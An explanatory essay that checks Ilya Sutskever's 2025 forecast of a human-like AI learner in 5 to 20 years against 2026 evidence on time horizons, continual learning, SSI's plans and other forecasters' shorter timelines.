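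At NeurIPS in December 2024, Sutskever said that pre-training as people knew it would end and that superintelligence would eventually follow, without saying when. In a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, he told graduates that AI would one day do everything people can do or learn to do. He said that some people expected this in three years, some in five and some in ten, but that the future was hard to predict. These talks are broadly consistent with the 2025 forecast, but we can't tell from them whether his estimate had changed.

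### Putting numbers on the range

Putting a probability on the range requires an assumption that Sutskever didn't make. Suppose he was 80% sure of it, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Suppose also that the wait follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times because it can't go below zero and it allows for very late dates. The median is then 10 years, since 10 is twice 5 and half of 20, which gives a date of late 2035.

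Under the same assumption, the chance of arrival before 2028 is about 0.2%. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the median, and the natural logarithm of 20/10 is 0.693, so one standard deviation is 0.693/1.28, or 0.54. The start of 2028 is 2.1 years after the interview, and the natural logarithm of 2.1/10 is −1.56, which is 2.9 standard deviations below the median.

This answer depends heavily on the assumption. If Sutskever was only 50% sure of his range, the median stays the same but the chance of arrival before 2028 rises about thirtyfold. If arrival is certain to fall within the range and every date in it is equally likely, the median moves to 12.5 years, in 2038.

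| Assumption (none of them Sutskever's) | Middle date | Chance before 2028 | Chance by the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% sure, lognormal | late 2035 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 50% sure, lognormal | late 2035 | 6% | 26% |
| Every date in the range equally likely | mid-2038 | 0% | under 1% |

The middle dates are safer to use than the small probabilities, because a rough spoken range is almost no evidence of how unlikely the speaker finds the extremes. On the 80% curve, the most likely year is 2033, which is the figure to compare with the 2027 in *AI 2027*. Sutskever therefore expected slower progress than that scenario, but all three versions still make a human-like learner more likely than not before 2040. None of them gives much probability to the next two years, whereas Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat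 top experts at almost everything before 2028.

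## How does the forecast look a year later?

By December 2026 current methods had not stalled, and there was no public sign of an AI that learns as well as a person. Both facts fit what Sutskever told Patel, but the second is only weak evidence for his dates. His range doesn't begin until late 2030, so only a surprisingly early arrival could have proved him wrong in the first year. The bigger change was in other people's forecasts, with several forecasters now expecting AI to overtake human experts before Sutskever's range starts.

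### Longer tasks and a famous proof

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of mostly software tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and it rates each task by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model solves nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and hardly any week-long tasks, its time horizon is four hours.

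In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

Part of that growth could come from how METR measures it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. It finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This doesn't explain the recent gains, which all came after models had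 passed 30 minutes.

The human times are uncertain too, since some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. At the current pace, though, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

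Mathematics advanced at least as dramatically. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

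Sutskever correctly predicted in the 2025 interview that current methods would keep improving, and anyone who took him to mean that AI had hit a wall was wrong. But he also said the methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and few people who heard that would have expected them to get as far as the Riemann hypothesis within a year.

None of this shows that models need less experience to learn something. METR measures how long a task takes people who already have the relevant skills, and it tests models that have already been trained. A model's time horizon could rise from one hour to 27 even if it needed just as much training as before. A model can also prove a great theorem after training on far more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime.

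The gains were also smaller on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The article attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to RL and notes that RL is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm. This is roughly what one would expect from Sutskever's story of the two students. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models also improved on hard-to-score tasks, so the difference is one of degree.

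### Learning on the job

A human-like learner would need continual learning, which the usual design of a language model makes difficult. Training sets the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, and they then stay fixed. If a user gives the model a document, the text stays in a temporary window and doesn't change the weights.

Software can get around this by saving notes and showing them to the model again later. The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this can help a lot, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when its software preserved its earlier reasoning. But the games in that test are short. After three years in a job, a model that relied on notes would have to find the right one among an enormous number each time, while an experienced nurse can change a dressing without looking up how.

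The other option is to let the weights change while the model is in use, but the main danger is forgetting. The same weights support many skills, so an adjustment that helps a model with one company's accounts may also damage its French or its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to train models during use led to an uncontrolled loss of information or of safety restraint. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material into the new training, but the amount of old material grows with every skill, and a model that needs engineers to retrain it on everything else after each lesson does not learn much like a person.

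A convincing demonstration would therefore have to test old skills as well as new ones. For example, a model could learn three unfamiliar jobs in a row, with about as much experience in each as a human trainee gets. Testers would then retest it on the first job and on a sample of the skills it had before it started. High scores on the third job alone would show only that the model can be retrained.

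Even the most bullish forecasters did not think such a learner existed yet. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast episode from late November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project still listed "data inefficiency" as a limitation of current systems. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate all AI research within about a year or two, so he would have had good reason to mention a human-like learner if he knew of one.

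### SSI's bigger computer

On 27 July 2026 SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to give it access to Vera Rubin, its newest computing platform, which would increase SSI's computing power roughly tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement from NVIDIA (2026), "and having access to a big NVIDIA computer will let us do so."

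Sutskever's order for a much bigger computer is consistent with his announcement of a return to the age of research. He had objected to scaling as a substitute for ideas, not to big computers. In his view, a researcher first looks for ideas in small experiments and then scales up the ones that work. His statement in July suggests that SSI thinks it has reached the second stage.

It is less clear how much this suggests about the 5-to-20-year range. Research can be worth scaling up and still fail at a larger scale. The announcement describes SSI's work only as a new direction towards "powerful and robustly aligned" AI and doesn't mention human-like learning, so the idea may concern safety as much as generalization.

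Nvidia invested after getting what the announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's research, so it has seen something outsiders haven't. Its investment is better evidence than a founder's optimism, though Nvidia also profits when AI companies use its chips. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) went further and reported that SSI had reached significant research milestones, but the announcement doesn't list any. SiliconANGLE also noted that SSI had raised more than $7 billion and had not yet released any notable models or papers.

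### The model that was due in August

Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in SSI, wrote that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the model or the company. In *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 linked his post to SSI and to a rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. The person who passed on the rumour called it unverified.

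Globes, citing unnamed experts, reported a more specific version, in which SSI's model updates its weights in real time as it reads a document and has overcome the forgetting problem. It also quoted a Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an anonymous company and said the model knew everything he had written in 15 years. The quotation could equally describe a model whose weights change or an ordinary model with a very large text window, and nothing in it connects the model to SSI.

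SSI does not seem to have released a model publicly by early December. Baker's remark is decent evidence that SSI had a launch in mind, because an investor is in a position to know. The claims about how the model learns are rumour. A model released in August would almost certainly not have been trained on the new Nvidia computers, so it would provide little evidence about whether SSI's research still works at a larger scale.

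A launch would also have meant a change of strategy for SSI, which Nvidia's announcement still describes as a "straight-shot" lab, one that plans not to sell weaker models first. But long timelines were only one of the reasons Sutskever had given Patel for such a change, so even a confirmed launch wouldn't show whether he now expects a longer wait.

It isn't clear whether Sutskever has changed his range. The July announcement contains no forecast, and Globes reported in late August that he was still silent. His confidence in SSI's research might mean he now favors the early end, but he had already called its progress "quite good" in the interview where he gave the range.

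### Other people's dates moved closer

Most of the shift among forecasters followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

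Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much speed-up by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

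Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for these forecasts, a weakness they share with Sutskever's. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the shift was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reported that Patel, who had asked Sutskever the original question, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

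Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He agreed that AI could speed up AI research, but doubted that better software could keep the process going for long without more computing power and data. He gave such a runaway process a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
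| Sutskever, 2025 | AI learns as well as a person | late 2030 to late 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Erdil | AI is more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | median of 2040 |

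Erdil's date of 2040 falls well within Sutskever's range. That range sounded short to many people in 2025 and now looks closer to the cautious end of forecasts. Erdil clearly disagrees with Lifland and colleagues, because he gives AI that outdoes human experts a lower chance of arriving by the end of 2028 than they give it of arriving by the end of 2027. Sutskever's range is harder to compare with either forecast because it is for AI that learns like a human rather than AI that outdoes experts. Both his range and the AI Futures Project's dates could be right if AI first overtakes experts at their existing work and only later learns new work as efficiently as they do.

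### Could AI find the missing method?

Sutskever expected a human-like learner to come first and then become superhuman by learning. Kokotajlo expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns like a human. He told Patel that once that research is automated, data inefficiency and similar limitations "will melt away relatively quickly", leaving systems that learn fast from all sorts of experience. If he is right, current methods could lead to a human-like learner even if they can't produce one directly.

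Current AI may be well suited to searching for a better learning method. A thousand copies of a model could each try a different change to the way a small network learns, and a program could measure how much text the network needs to reach a fixed score. Each attempt would get a clear result, as in coding or mathematics. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks mainly because it did well at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. If Sutskever is right that major ideas have needed little computing power, the copies wouldn't need a giant computer to find one.

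Even a modest speed-up would matter. Suppose human researchers would have needed until late 2035, ten years after the interview, but AI makes the work go 1.7 times as fast from late 2026. The remaining nine years of work would then take a little over five, which moves the date to early 2032. If the speed-up grows over time, the date comes even sooner. But Sutskever may already have allowed for some help from AI, in which case his range should be shortened by less.

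There are good reasons to doubt it would go so smoothly. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, and the models failed to design useful tests, which suggests they are weak at deciding what is worth trying. The missing principle might also be something nobody would think to include among the thousand ideas.

Computing power could also become a limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from more research labour rules out the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck, but that it could still become one later. He adds that some improvements may work only in very large models. If the missing method is one of these, small experiments would never reveal it, and the automated researchers would have to wait for the same large computers as everyone else.

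### Experts that learn slowly

An AI could also outperform every expert without the missing method, because a company can make up for slow learning with a great deal of practice. A person needs years to get 10,000 hours of practice at drafting contracts, but 10,000 copies of a model can do an hour each, and the company can use the combined results to update one set of weights. To a customer, the model would seem to have learned the job in about an hour, even though it needed 10,000 hours of practice.

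Training on simulated practice works for any job that a company can simulate and grade, and the number of such jobs grows as AI gets better at building the simulations. For example, when the law changes, the company can generate thousands of imaginary cases under the new law and retrain the model. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of AI that beats top experts could come true this way, since it depends on how well the AI does the work, regardless of how much practice it took.

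The approach struggles when experience is scarce and nobody can create more. A new manager at a chemical plant has to learn how that plant behaves from perhaps a dozen faults a year, some of them dangerous. Running ten thousand copies of a model wouldn't produce more faults to learn from, and a simulation helps only if somebody already understands the plant well enough to build one. A person who learns from each fault would have an advantage there, even over a model that knows more chemistry than anyone alive.

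Sutskever's eager teenager would be good at this, but for a while it might be worse than existing models at nearly everything else. A company could therefore build the system he described and find that it scores lower than an older chatbot on most of the usual tests.
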